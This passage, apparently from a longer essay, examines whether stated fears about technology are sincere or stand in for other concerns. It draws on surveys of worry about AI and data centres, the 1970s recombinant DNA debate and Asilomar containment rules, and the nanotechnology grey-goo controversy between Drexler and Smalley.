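### Asking an open question

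People who must choose from a fixed list of answers can't report a worry that isn't on it. In *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) asked people for their biggest *environmental* concern about data centres. More than 45% chose electricity use and 27% chose water use, but nobody could choose jobs or the power of technology companies.

The problem also affects broader surveys. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes an October 2025 survey in which the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 people in the United States to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, followed by job losses, but the list did not include ordinary mistakes by AI systems. PYMNTS's *AI Hallucinations Worry Users More Than Threat of Job Loss, Anthropic Says* reports that when the AI company Anthropic interviewed 81,000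 AI users, mistakes were the most common main worry, at just under 27%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22%. Regular users see more of AI's mistakes than other people do, so the format of the questions may explain only part of the difference.

Open answers have weaknesses too, because people repeat what has been in the news and adjust what they say to the listener, as the Cumbrian sheep farmers did around neighbours who worked at Sellafield. If Edelman was right that some motives are subconscious, even a frank speaker can't report them. Comparing what people say in several settings helps. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI and then discussed the topics they found in 57 interviews. They interviewed AI professionals, so the interviews show little about what the public means, but the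 method would suit a study of residents. If a resident mentions water only at the planning board and jobs everywhere else, that is stronger evidence than any single interview could provide.

### Distrust, knowledge and general worry

If people believe a claim because of evidence about the hazard, their belief should vary with how much they know about the hazard. If they believe it because of how they feel about the people in charge, trust in those people should predict belief better than knowledge does. The Clearer Thinking survey covers part of this test. Travis M. used 12 characteristics to predict people's average concern about AI, including age, education, income, politics and self-rated knowledge of AI. Together they explained only 8% of the variance, so using them was hardly better than guessing the same average for everyone. Self-rated knowledge did not predict concern. Women and spiritual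 people were slightly more concerned.

That result counts against the idea that ignorance drives worry about AI, but it doesn't show that distrust of institutions does, because distrust was not among the 12 characteristics. People may also misjudge their own knowledge, and knowing about AI in general is different from knowing about a particular danger.

The survey's other main result looks more like diffuse anxiety. People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others, and a single general factor accounted for about half the variance across all 16 problems. Some of that may come from people who choose high numbers on any scale. But respondents did not rate every problem alike, and were clearly least concerned about AI systems themselves suffering.

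People also distinguish sharply between uses of AI. *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) asked 589 Americans about 100 applications. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) predicted 91.4% of the variance in how acceptable an application was. This is compatible with the 8% figure, which concerns differences between people rather than between applications. People can be uneasy about AI in general and still judge carefully what a particular system is for.

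*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) comes closer to measuring distrust. Among people who thought current regulation was not strict enough, 59.8% were likely to be strongly concerned that AI would become uncontrollable, compared with 28.7% of those who thought it was appropriate. But either view could influence the other, since people who expect AI to become uncontrollable have reason to find regulation too weak.

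Even if distrust of a company clearly leads people to believe a claim, the claim may not be a stand-in. If the company has understated its water use before, a resident who doubts its new forecast is reasoning sensibly about water. To count as evidence of a stand-in, her distrust should predict her belief even when the estimate comes from a source she has no reason to doubt, such as a hydrologist chosen by the residents.

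### Priorities and behaviour

Someone who believes that a technology may soon cause a disaster should treat it as urgent. *AI Data Center Research Brief Deck* (2026), from the American campaign group Climate Power, reports that AI came 30th out of 40 issues when people repeatedly chose the most important one facing the country, though it was rising faster than any other. This low ranking alone can't show whether people who voice alarming claims about AI believe them literally, because the question asked about the most important issue *today*, and someone can expect a catastrophe in ten years and still put this month's rent first.

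Inaction is also ambiguous, because one household can do little about a danger to society as a whole. Parents who feared Alar could stop buying apples, but in the Clearer Thinking survey, 43% of people were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives.

Actions that take real effort are more informative. During the sniper attacks around Washington, DC, in October 2002, some drivers travelled long distances to buy petrol in Virginia. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think this almost certainly raised their overall risk of death. The drivers had neglected the odds, but they were clearly afraid of the sniper. Looking at such actions gives researchers a way round the main weakness of the first test. When people don't respond to the size of a hazard but go to real trouble to avoid it, sincere fear is a better explanation than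 a stand-in.

### Problems with the questions

Surveys often ask how concerned people are about a possible disaster. One person may answer "very concerned" because she thinks the disaster is likely, and another because it would be terrible, even though he thinks the chance is one in a million. This is a particular problem for polls about human extinction. Surveys can remove most of the ambiguity by asking separately how likely the event is and how bad it would be.

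People also tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. The Rainey Center, an American policy group, reported that support for data centres "swings" by a net 31 points when voters learn that the centres recycle water. The blogger Andy Masley, discussing a poll result about water recycling, pointed out that people had read a favourable argument, been asked whether it changed their view, and ticked "more supportive". Other favourable arguments, including one that AI can fight inflation, produced similar shifts. An experiment like Clark and Halsey's avoids this problem because each person sees one version and nobody has to report a change of mind.

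Answers may also depend on whether a question asks about concern, which brings harms to mind, or optimism, which brings benefits to mind. Travis M. suggests this is one reason some surveys find Americans worried about AI and others find them hopeful. Some answers are just confused. In the March 2026 survey by Clark and colleagues, about 10% of people supported both a ban on data centres and a new data centre in their own county. A researcher who saw only those answers might look for a hidden motive when people had misread a question.

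### Can anyone refute the diagnosis?

Calling a resident's concern about water a stand-in may sound like politely telling her that she doesn't mean it. The claim can also become impossible to refute. An analyst can say that water was never the issue if she still objects after the company fixes the water supply, or that the deeper fear will emerge later if she stops objecting.

These tests require a researcher to say beforehand which result would count against calling a claim a stand-in, and such results do occur. Friis and Riley found that support for automation rose sharply once people imagined AI that performed better. Findings on data centres conflict. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed a November 2025 poll described in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, concluded that people judge them much like other big industrial projects. The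 University of Virginia's National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concluded that people are judging the whole AI industry. Opinion may have changed between the two studies, or the choice of comparisons may have mattered, but the results could have contradicted either conclusion.

The complaint about disrespect is stronger when analysts test only one side. A mayor who says that a data centre is vital to national security may mainly want the tax revenue, and researchers can ask whether he would still support it without the security benefit. They should also be careful about applying their results to individuals. If a survey shows that a third of a town's opponents would accept the data centre if it used no water, researchers still can't tell from it whether the woman speaking at the planning board is one of them.

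## Recombinant DNA: a debate narrowed to containment

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Many feared at first that the technique could endanger public health, but within about a decade most had concluded that nearly all such work was safe. The episode is therefore a rare test of whether opposition to a technology fades once scientists judge it largely safe.

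### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

The technique relies on restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular sequences. One of them, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends that attach to other DNA cut by the same enzyme. A researcher can use it to join a piece of toad DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and then put the plasmid into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. As the bacteria multiply, they copy the toad DNA along with their own.

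In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during most of the controversy that followed, recounts in his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that the microbiologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to object. Pollack pointed out that the virus could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and that Berg meant to put its genes into "a bug that grows in your gut".

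This was a technical claim about risk, and it depended on several steps. The bacteria would have to escape from the laboratory, survive in someone's gut, pass the virus's DNA to that person's cells in working order, and turn those cells cancerous. Biologists could in principle test each step, but in 1971 they had little evidence about any of them.

The worry was plausible because researchers had already found SV40 in batches of polio vaccine, and many vaccinated people had antibodies to it. Berg postponed the *E. coli* part of his experiment and prompted a meeting on tumour viruses, which about 100 scientists attended in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They found no case of a known virus causing cancer in humans, and the data on several million people who had received contaminated vaccine suggested no change in cancer rates.

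### From three questions to one

Public discussion of the new biology had been much broader than this. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, reports that the term "genetic engineering" was already common in the media of the early 1970s, and that "human genetic engineering" had still darker associations. Biologists discussed these issues too. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Berg and about 80 others stayed up until midnight at a session on the political and social implications of genetic engineering.

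*A Controversy On Tape* lists three open questions about the new technique: whether altered organisms could endanger public health, whether it was ethical to move genes between species, and whether the technique would eventually lead to the genetic engineering of people. Only the health question reached an official committee.

At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, the biologist Herbert Boyer described how the enzyme EcoRI could be used to splice DNA from different origins. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Paul Berg in charge. Meanwhile, some scientists were asking for plasmids to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up. He told Time that he "was really shocked" by the requests.

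In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked NIH to set up a committee to evaluate the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting of "involved scientists".

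Besides settling which experiments should stop, the letter left the discussion to people who worked with hazardous organisms, and each of its remedies was meant to keep those organisms from spreading. Scientists everywhere observed the pause, which the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

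### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, attended the international meeting, which Berg also held at Asilomar. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told them on the first morning that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

The participants nearly failed to agree. When one working group proposed a detailed classification of experiments, James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, responded by calling for an end to the pause without such restrictions. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, thought his own working group's proposals on animal viruses were too lax and wrote a minority report by himself.

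Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, helped break the deadlock by promoting *biological containment*. Until then, discussion had mostly been about physical barriers such as sealed rooms and filters. Brenner wanted researchers to use bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do no harm. One group drafted a design for a safer virus overnight.

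With both kinds of barrier available, the participants could debate how much containment an experiment needed, and a scientist who thought it dangerous could ask for a higher level instead of a ban. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It acknowledged that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and provided for changing them as evidence came in. It also called for postponing a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

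On the last morning, an overwhelming majority voted that work should proceed with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including Watson and Boyer's collaborator Stanley Cohen, who said he could not support something without seeing the wording.

A session with lawyers the evening before had helped to produce this unity. One of them, Roger Dworkin, explained negligence and liability to the scientists, and suggested in passing that the secretary of labour might end up with authority over their research. Fredrickson writes that the lawyers' predictions made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. Narrowing the debate to containment thus helped them keep control of its outcome, whether or not anyone intended this.

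### What the organisers left out

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, deny that the organisers overlooked the ethics of engineering plants, animals and people. They write that leaving it off the agenda was "deliberate", partly because time was short and partly because such uses were speculative and far off. Maxine Singer, a biochemist at NIH, had helped to organise the meeting.

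That defence works less well for biological weapons. The South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the organisers knew many participants were worried about such weapons but excluded the subject because they expected alarmist reactions, and justified this by saying that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. Three months after the meeting, Baltimore (1975) wrote to the US arms control agency on behalf of the American organisers to ask whether the convention covered recombinant DNA. He said the meeting had not discussed weapons because the organisers were more concerned about the effects of current research on public health. His letter shows that they took the danger seriously, but also that they had not been sure the treaty applied. The danger was not remote, since by the newspaper's account the Soviet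 Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was already proposing secret weapons work with the technique.

The organisers also gave little attention to the question of who should decide. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate their field alone and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. Its signatories included Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. Participants received copies of the letter on the third morning but never formally discussed it.

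Some ethical and social questions did come up at the conference. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues list "ethical and legal concerns" as one of five subject areas, and Daniel Singer, who chaired the lawyers' session, told the scientists that the benefits and risks of their work were social as well as scientific. But the final statement did not address his point. Its recommendations concern laboratories, host organisms, training and further research on hazards.

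### The rules of 1976

The day after the Asilomar meeting ended, a new NIH committee adopted the participants' provisional statement as interim rules. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. Their four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, roughly followed the Asilomar scale.

| Asilomar level | Main precautions | Nearest NIH level |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | P1 |
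| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets | P2 |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure lower than outside the room, weakened host organisms | P3 |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested hosts | P4 |

A second scale ranked the bacteria. EK1 meant ordinary *E. coli* K-12, which already survived poorly after decades in laboratories. EK2 meant a strain so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. EK3 meant that feeding tests in animals or people had confirmed the weakness.

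A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so spilling that much of an EK2 strain might leave ten that could pass on the foreign DNA. Spilling ten litres might leave 100,000, which is one reason the rules restricted large batches. Researchers could also use stronger physical containment to make up for weaker biological containment, or the reverse. To clone random fragments of primate DNA, they could use an EK3 strain in a P3 laboratory or an EK2 strain in a P4 laboratory.

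These rules answered Pollack's question precisely. But they applied to NIH-funded research, not to private companies, and they provided no way to object to an experiment's purpose.

### Cambridge asks who decides

On 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on a P3 laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. Opponents included the Harvard biologists Ruth Hubbard and George Wald, who objected to doing such work in a crowded city. Opponents also pointed out that the old biology building had ants that nobody had managed to get rid of. This was a practical objection to the containment plan, because an ant can carry bacteria out of a room whatever the air pressure.

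Mayor Alfred Vellucci had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. At the hearing he asked the scientists to avoid jargon, then asked whether scientists ever made mistakes or showed poor judgement, and whether they could guarantee that there was no risk. He also warned the press about incurable diseases and monsters. His questions were partly about bacteria and partly about whether a rich university could impose a danger on its neighbours and be the only judge of it.

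Vellucci wanted a two-year ban, but in July the council asked for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work, which it later extended. The city also appointed a review board of eight residents, none of whom did recombinant DNA research. They included a heating-oil dealer, a nun who worked in a hospital, a structural engineer and a doctor. The board heard witnesses from both sides over several months and held a mock trial at which scientists argued the case.

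In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under stricter conditions than NIH required. P3 experiments would need at least an EK2 strain, and laboratories would have to try to monitor whether the bacteria survived in their workers' guts. The council wrote the conditions into law the following month.

The verdict is good evidence that lay people could understand the hazard. The board took the technical claim seriously, found it partly answered and asked for specific improvements. But even this board of ordinary citizens had to rule on containment, and could only note that the controversy raised philosophical issues beyond what the city had asked it to settle and that such decisions should not belong to the scientific establishment alone.

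### The wider fears reach Congress

Other critics raised both the hazard and larger objections. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose measurements had helped Watson and Francis Crick to work out the structure of DNA, had remarked that Asilomar was probably the first time the incendiaries had formed their own fire brigade. In June 1976 he wrote to *Science* to ask why anyone would choose a bacterium that lives inside people, and whether a few scientists had the right to interfere irreversibly with the results of millions of years of evolution. A weaker strain of *E. coli* would answer the first, technical question but not the question about rights.

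*Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article on the dispute in Science for the People's magazine, refers in the same sentence to "grim hazards" and to scenarios for genetic engineering that no longer seemed so far-fetched. Distillations, a history of science magazine, describes a television discussion in which the MIT biologist Ethan Signer sat beside Berg and warned that the technique could lead to "genetic engineering of people". Protesters made the same point with a banner that quoted Hitler on creating the perfect race. The argument over bacteria had given all these critics an audience for this fear, which they expressed openly rather than hiding it behind a claim about bacteria.

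Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978. The most ambitious, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have extended the rules to industry and given control to a national commission on which scientists were a minority. It addressed who should decide as well as what was safe. Scientists lobbied hard against it, and Berg told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many colleagues. Kennedy withdrew his support for the bill in September 1977, and none of the bills became law.

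### The hazard shrinks

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, spent much of the pause building a safer strain of *E. coli*. The strain could not make its cell wall without a chemical missing from the human gut, and bile salts killed it. Curtiss named it χ1776 for the American bicentennial, and NIH approved it as an EK2 host at the end of 1976. It was safe, but it was slow and awkward to grow, and many researchers disliked working with it.

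In June 1977 about 50 scientists, including specialists in infectious disease, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts. The chairman reported their unanimous view that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into a cause of epidemics. To spread, a gut bacterium needs many traits at once, such as the ability to stick to the intestine and to survive outside the body, and K-12 had lost too many of them. Two British scientists had brought evidence of K-12's weakness to Asilomar two years earlier, but Fredrickson thinks the debate there moved too fast for anyone to reflect on it.

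That conclusion covered only the early steps of Pollack's chain. Critics pointed out that K-12 might still pass its DNA to hardier bacteria and that a laboratory worker could fall ill without starting an epidemic.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH tested the later steps with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. Mice catch it so easily that very small doses leave antibodies in their blood. Rowe, Martin and colleagues put the virus's complete DNA into plasmids in weakened *E. coli*, gave mice the living bacteria by mouth or injection, and later checked their blood for antibodies. None of the mice became infected. When the researchers cut the viral DNA out of the plasmids and injected it, mice did become infected, so the DNA still worked but the bacteria had not delivered it.

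A second set of experiments gave a less clear-cut result. The team used a virus that infects bacteria as the carrier, and in some cases inserted two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end, which makes it easier for an animal cell to recover one complete copy. Some of this material infected mice when injected, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself. Rowe and Martin found the experiments as a whole reassuring. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon replied in *Nature* in 1979 that the experiments had shown that a new route of infection was possible. Both readings fit the data. The experiments indicated that the outcome originally feared was very unlikely for one virus in one host, but they did not test toxin genes or other microbes.

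The tests had also taken a long time, because the rules required a P4 laboratory and the researchers had to wait until 1978 for one at Fort Detrick, Maryland, a former centre of biological weapons research. Scientists had foreseen such burdens. At the 1973 meeting, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety spending would leave money for fewer grants, and said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in exchange for controlling cancer. Watson replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the work. After Asilomar, many participants had to ask their universities for new secure laboratories.

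NIH first relaxed its rules substantially at the end of 1978, a few months before the polyoma results were published. It relied heavily on expert judgement from Falmouth and a similar meeting in England, and it later relaxed the rules further. Berg and Singer report that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and some were part of the curriculum in good high schools. Researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health.

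### Did the other worries go away?

Fear of escaped bacteria largely faded. Cambridge, which had once stopped the research, became one of the world's main centres of the biotechnology industry. For many people, then, the laboratory hazard seems to have been the real objection, or at least the only one they felt strongly enough to act on.

Worries about ownership grew instead. Cohen and Boyer had applied for a patent on their technique in 1974, before the Asilomar conference. Ananda Chakrabarty of General Electric attended the conference, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that he could patent a bacterium he had altered to break down oil. Leaders of the main Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organisations promptly wrote to President Carter to ask who would control the new forms of life. In 1995 religious leaders from 80 faiths and denominations opposed patents on human genes and engineered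 animals.

Old disputes also resurfaced around modified crops. Torgersen (2004) writes in *The real and perceived risks of genetically modified organisms* that social and economic considerations "tend to hide behind scientific risk issues". Fear of human genetic engineering also persisted. Berg and Singer called the prospect of a new eugenics perhaps the most deeply felt concern of 1995. They replied that nobody should consider altering human eggs or sperm without clear medical benefit and an assurance of complete safety, so they answered a moral worry partly with a safety standard. Twenty years later, Berg and Baltimore joined a call to delay making heritable changes with the gene-editing tool CRISPR until there had been wider discussion. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos.

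These events fit a simple account in which the safety question was sincere and pushed the other questions off the official agenda for a few years. Some people, most obviously Vellucci, then used the safety question to raise the others again. The events don't show that the worry about gut bacteria had stood in for other fears all along, because people had worried openly about human genetic engineering before anyone worried about *E. coli*. Crops in open fields and edited embryos also carry physical risks of their own.

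### A tractable question, or a convenient one?

Berg defends the narrow focus by arguing that it worked. The scientists chose an urgent question that evidence could settle, began with strict rules and loosened them as they learned more. Berg and Singer contrast this with environmental rules that come only after a disaster, or stay in force after a risk proves minimal. They add that public debate helped build support for a measured approach and that the country avoided restrictive laws.

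Fredrickson warns against judging Asilomar by the fact that none of the hazards appeared, since nobody there could have known they wouldn't. The same caution applies to Berg's argument. The good outcome shows that the technique was mostly safe, but not that molecular biologists were the right people to choose which question to debate.

Historians have concentrated on that choice. Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics*, compares American and British policy from 1972 to 1982 and finds that interest groups competed to control the technology, with gene patents and the future of research at stake as well as public safety. She argues that new evidence alone does not explain why the controls were relaxed, since much was still uncertain at the time and commercial pressure was growing. Sheldon Krimsky, who had sat on the Cambridge review board, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that scientists turned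 a social controversy into a technical problem that they were best placed to solve.

The polyoma results and the long safety record make it hard to believe that NIH relaxed the rules *only* because of commercial pressure. But the critics' main point holds even if every decision about containment was correct. People who define a problem as one of containment also decide whose knowledge counts. A discussion limited to safeguards such as air locks excludes a resident's question about who will own the results.

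Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, goes further, arguing that Asilomar-style self-regulation may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but has ultimately produced "reactive distrust". The history of genetically modified food gives this claim only mixed support. Torgersen notes that resistance to such food was far weaker in the United States, where the Asilomar model began, than in Europe. Distrust may have had other causes, or self-regulation alone may not have been enough to produce it.

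### The questions return to Asilomar

In February 2025 more than 300 people, among them social scientists, artists, regulators and representatives of indigenous organisations, met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. Cernea Clark (2025) reports in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that the organisers put pathogen research and biological weapons on the programme, along with AI, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms, and the future of biotechnology in general. The historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, described three competing memories of the 1975 conference: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, and an elitist attempt to avoid regulation.

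Weapons, once too alarming to discuss, turned out to be one of the easier questions. The campaign group Biosafety Now's *spineless again* reports agreement on red lines around bioweapons research and "mirror life", bacteria built from mirror images of natural molecules. It also cites the zoologist and historian Matthew Cobb, who took part and considers weapons among the most significant issues missing in 1975.

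The wider agenda produced weaker results. Participants in the 2025 meeting issued 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only about a tenth of them. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that the scientists of 1975 made a promise about their own conduct, which NIH could turn into rules, whereas the entreaties were requests for others to act and committed their signatories to nothing. This may count in Berg's favour, since a single narrow question was easier to turn into policy. But the 1975 meeting also had a moratorium to lift and a funding agency waiting for its advice, which the 2025 meeting lacked. One participant, the bioscientist Joff Silberg, called the 2025 meeting the first leg of a relay race. Making Science Public found little change on the question that Science for the People had raised. The public was still mainly an audience and rarely had a say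 in what responsibility should mean or who could refuse consent.

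## Nanotechnology: from self-replicating machines to particle toxicity

A generation after scientists at Asilomar narrowed a broad dispute to one technical claim, the dispute over nanotechnology shifted from one technical claim to another. Around 2000, the best-known fear was that microscopic machines would copy themselves until they had consumed all life on Earth. By 2006, campaigners and regulators were mostly arguing about whether tiny manufactured particles were toxic.

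Nanotechnology is the control of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Materials can behave differently at this size, so manufacturers add nanoparticles to paints, textiles and cosmetics to change how these products perform. Morris (2010), in *Risk, Language, and Power*, cites estimates that 500 to 1,000 products used nanotechnology by late 2009. The American engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised the word in the 1980s, had used it for the far more ambitious idea of machines that could build objects by putting molecules exactly where a designer chose.

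### A machine that copies itself

Drexler described these machines, which he called assemblers, in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces his design. In it, a box smaller than a living cell supports a robot arm a hundred atoms long. A tape controls the arm's movements, conveyors bring it molecules, and the arm bonds them to whatever it is building. If the tape contains instructions for building the assembler itself, the arm can build a copy.

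Drexler allowed a billion atoms for the whole machine and a working speed of a million atoms per second, so one copy takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Each copy then makes copies of its own, and the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds. After *t* seconds, one machine has become

2^(t/1,000)

machines. Ten hours contain 36 periods of 1,000 seconds, so the total by then is 2^36, or about 69 billion. If only the original machine could make copies, it would have made just 36.

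A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms. If the machines are mostly carbon, their combined mass grows like this:

| Time | Doublings | Number of machines | Combined mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | About 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | About 1.5 tonnes |
| 38 hours | 138 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | More than the Earth |

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the machines never run short of material or energy. The fastest bacteria double almost as quickly, every 15 to 20 minutes, but soon run out of food. The danger therefore depends on what the machines can consume. Drexler imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could feed on almost anything alive, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", which he called the grey goo problem. In a letter that opens *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his book,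 Drexler (2006) points out that he had also explained why a sensibly designed assembler would need specially prepared materials and be harmless without them.

### How fast could it spread?

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to put limits on the scenario. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, started from a machine even more alarming than Drexler's, with only 70 million atoms and a copying time of about 100 seconds. The carbon in all living things could supply about 7 × 10³² of them. If the population grows continuously by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 100 seconds, it reaches that number after

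100 × ln(7 × 10³²) ≈ 7,600 seconds,

or just over two hours.

Freitas then described obstacles that would slow the machines' spread. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point. Somebody could cut this to about 40 minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites, but that would be an attack rather than a laboratory accident. Raw materials would also run short. Some designs were 8% sulphur by weight, while the human body is about 0.2% sulphur, so waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

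The most important limit was heat, because taking living matter apart and rebuilding it as machinery would release a great deal of energy. Freitas calculated that machines working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to finish. Faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect. He also thought an accident was highly unlikely, because building a machine that could consume every kind of living matter would take a long, deliberate effort.

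These calculations make an overnight catastrophe implausible, but they don't rule out grey goo. Twenty months is not long, and Freitas's reassurance depends on somebody watching for the heat and having defences ready. He was also calculating the limits of a machine that existed only on paper.

### From a book to the headlines

Grey goo reached a much wider audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote about it in Wired magazine. Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He argued that one robot can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Grey goo was one example in his larger argument that small groups would gain the power to kill on a huge scale, and that intelligent machines might replace people altogether. Joy stated these larger fears openly, but "grey goo"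 was much easier to remember and repeat than the rest of his essay.

Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. University of Toronto Magazine describes the novel's villains as swarms of tiny flying robots that evolve and infect people. The novel gives readers a vivid example to recall, though it is not evidence that such machines are possible.

The ETC Group, a campaign organisation that had fought genetically modified crops, took up nanotechnology at about the same time. *From Bio to Nano*, by Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues, quotes the group's 2003 demand that governments halt commercial production of new nanomaterials while they evaluated the "socioeconomic, health and environmental implications". The demand covered ordinary particles as well as Drexler's machines. ETC stands for Erosion, Technology and Concentration, where the last word refers to corporate power, and the group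 was open about its concern with who owned the technology as well as whether it was safe.

In 2003 Prince Charles asked questions about nanotechnology, and the British press turned them into a story about grey goo. Green Liberal Democrats' *Will grey goo take over the world?* suggests that reporters relied mainly on Drexler's 1986 book because so few people knew about nanotechnology. Physics World later described banner headlines about nanorobots transforming the planet. The same year, Britain's Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, wrote in a book on threats to humanity that grey goo would break no known physical law. This is weak support, since many physically possible things will never be built, but it meant that scientists could not dismiss the headlines as simple ignorance.

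### Drexler against Smalley

The chemist Richard Smalley dismissed fears of self-replicating machines. He had won a Nobel Prize for helping to discover fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon, and was a leading advocate of public funding for nanotechnology. In December 2003 a chemists' magazine printed four letters between him and Drexler. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced them.

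Smalley argued in 2001 that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a chemical reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they were moving would stick to them. Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. They would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and enzymes already do something similar in living cells.

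Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that no chemistry in water can make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If the assembler worked without water, he argued, it would need a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler wrote that he meant a dry factory where conveyors carried the molecules and neighbouring groups of atoms served as the solvent. In his last letter, Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love.

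Smalley's final point was his best, because he asked how many useful reactions would work reliably, and Drexler had theoretical calculations but no working device. Smalley had not shown that the number was too small, either. The New Atlantis (2004) described the two men as talking past each other. A US National Research Council committee reviewed Drexler's ideas in 2006 and asked for experiments. Drexler quotes the committee as finding that properties such as speed and error rates could be "calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence".

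Both men were also arguing about money and public opinion. According to Baum, Smalley believed that speculation about the dangers of nanotechnology threatened public support for it. He ended the exchange by accusing Drexler of scaring children. Drexler warned that calming people with false claims of impossibility would lead to a backlash. People can express a wider worry by denying a risk as well as by warning of one, and Smalley's worry was about losing research funds. That worry doesn't affect whether he was right about the chemistry.

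By then Drexler no longer thought that anyone needed self-copying machines. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that fixed factories, which do not copy themselves, would be a simpler way to manufacture things. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press release about the paper, still described runaway replicators as theoretically possible. But if factories are easier to build and more useful, nobody has a commercial reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require, although someone who wanted a weapon might still have a reason to do it.

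### Particles take over

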